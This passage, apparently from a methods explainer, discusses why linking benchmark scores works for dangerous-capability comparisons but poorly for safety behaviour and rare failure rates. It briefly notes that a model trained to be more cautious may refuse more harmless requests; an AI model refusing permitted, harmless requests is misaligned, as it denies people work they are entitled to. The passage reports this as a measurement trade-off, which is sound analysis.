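| Does it fail less often in safety tests? | Usually poor | Possible, but imprecise when failures are rare |

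Linking can help compare dangerous capabilities, as in the Mythos review, because skill at hacking tends to rise with general ability. It is less suited to safety behaviour because the formula assumes that a model with a higher C does better on every benchmark, while how a model responds to a dangerous request also depends on what its developer trained it to do. If a developer makes a model more cautious, the model may give fewer harmful answers but refuse more harmless requests. No single safety score would describe that change, because the model would do better on one safety test and worse on another.

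The problem is worse for rare failures. Cutting a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% changes the log-odds by 0.7, as much as the new model's 17-point lead at the start of this section, but on 400 items the drop could easily be due to chance. Safety tests also provide few reliable links because developers often change their policies and graders. Regrading the older model's stored responses, where they exist, is a better starting point.
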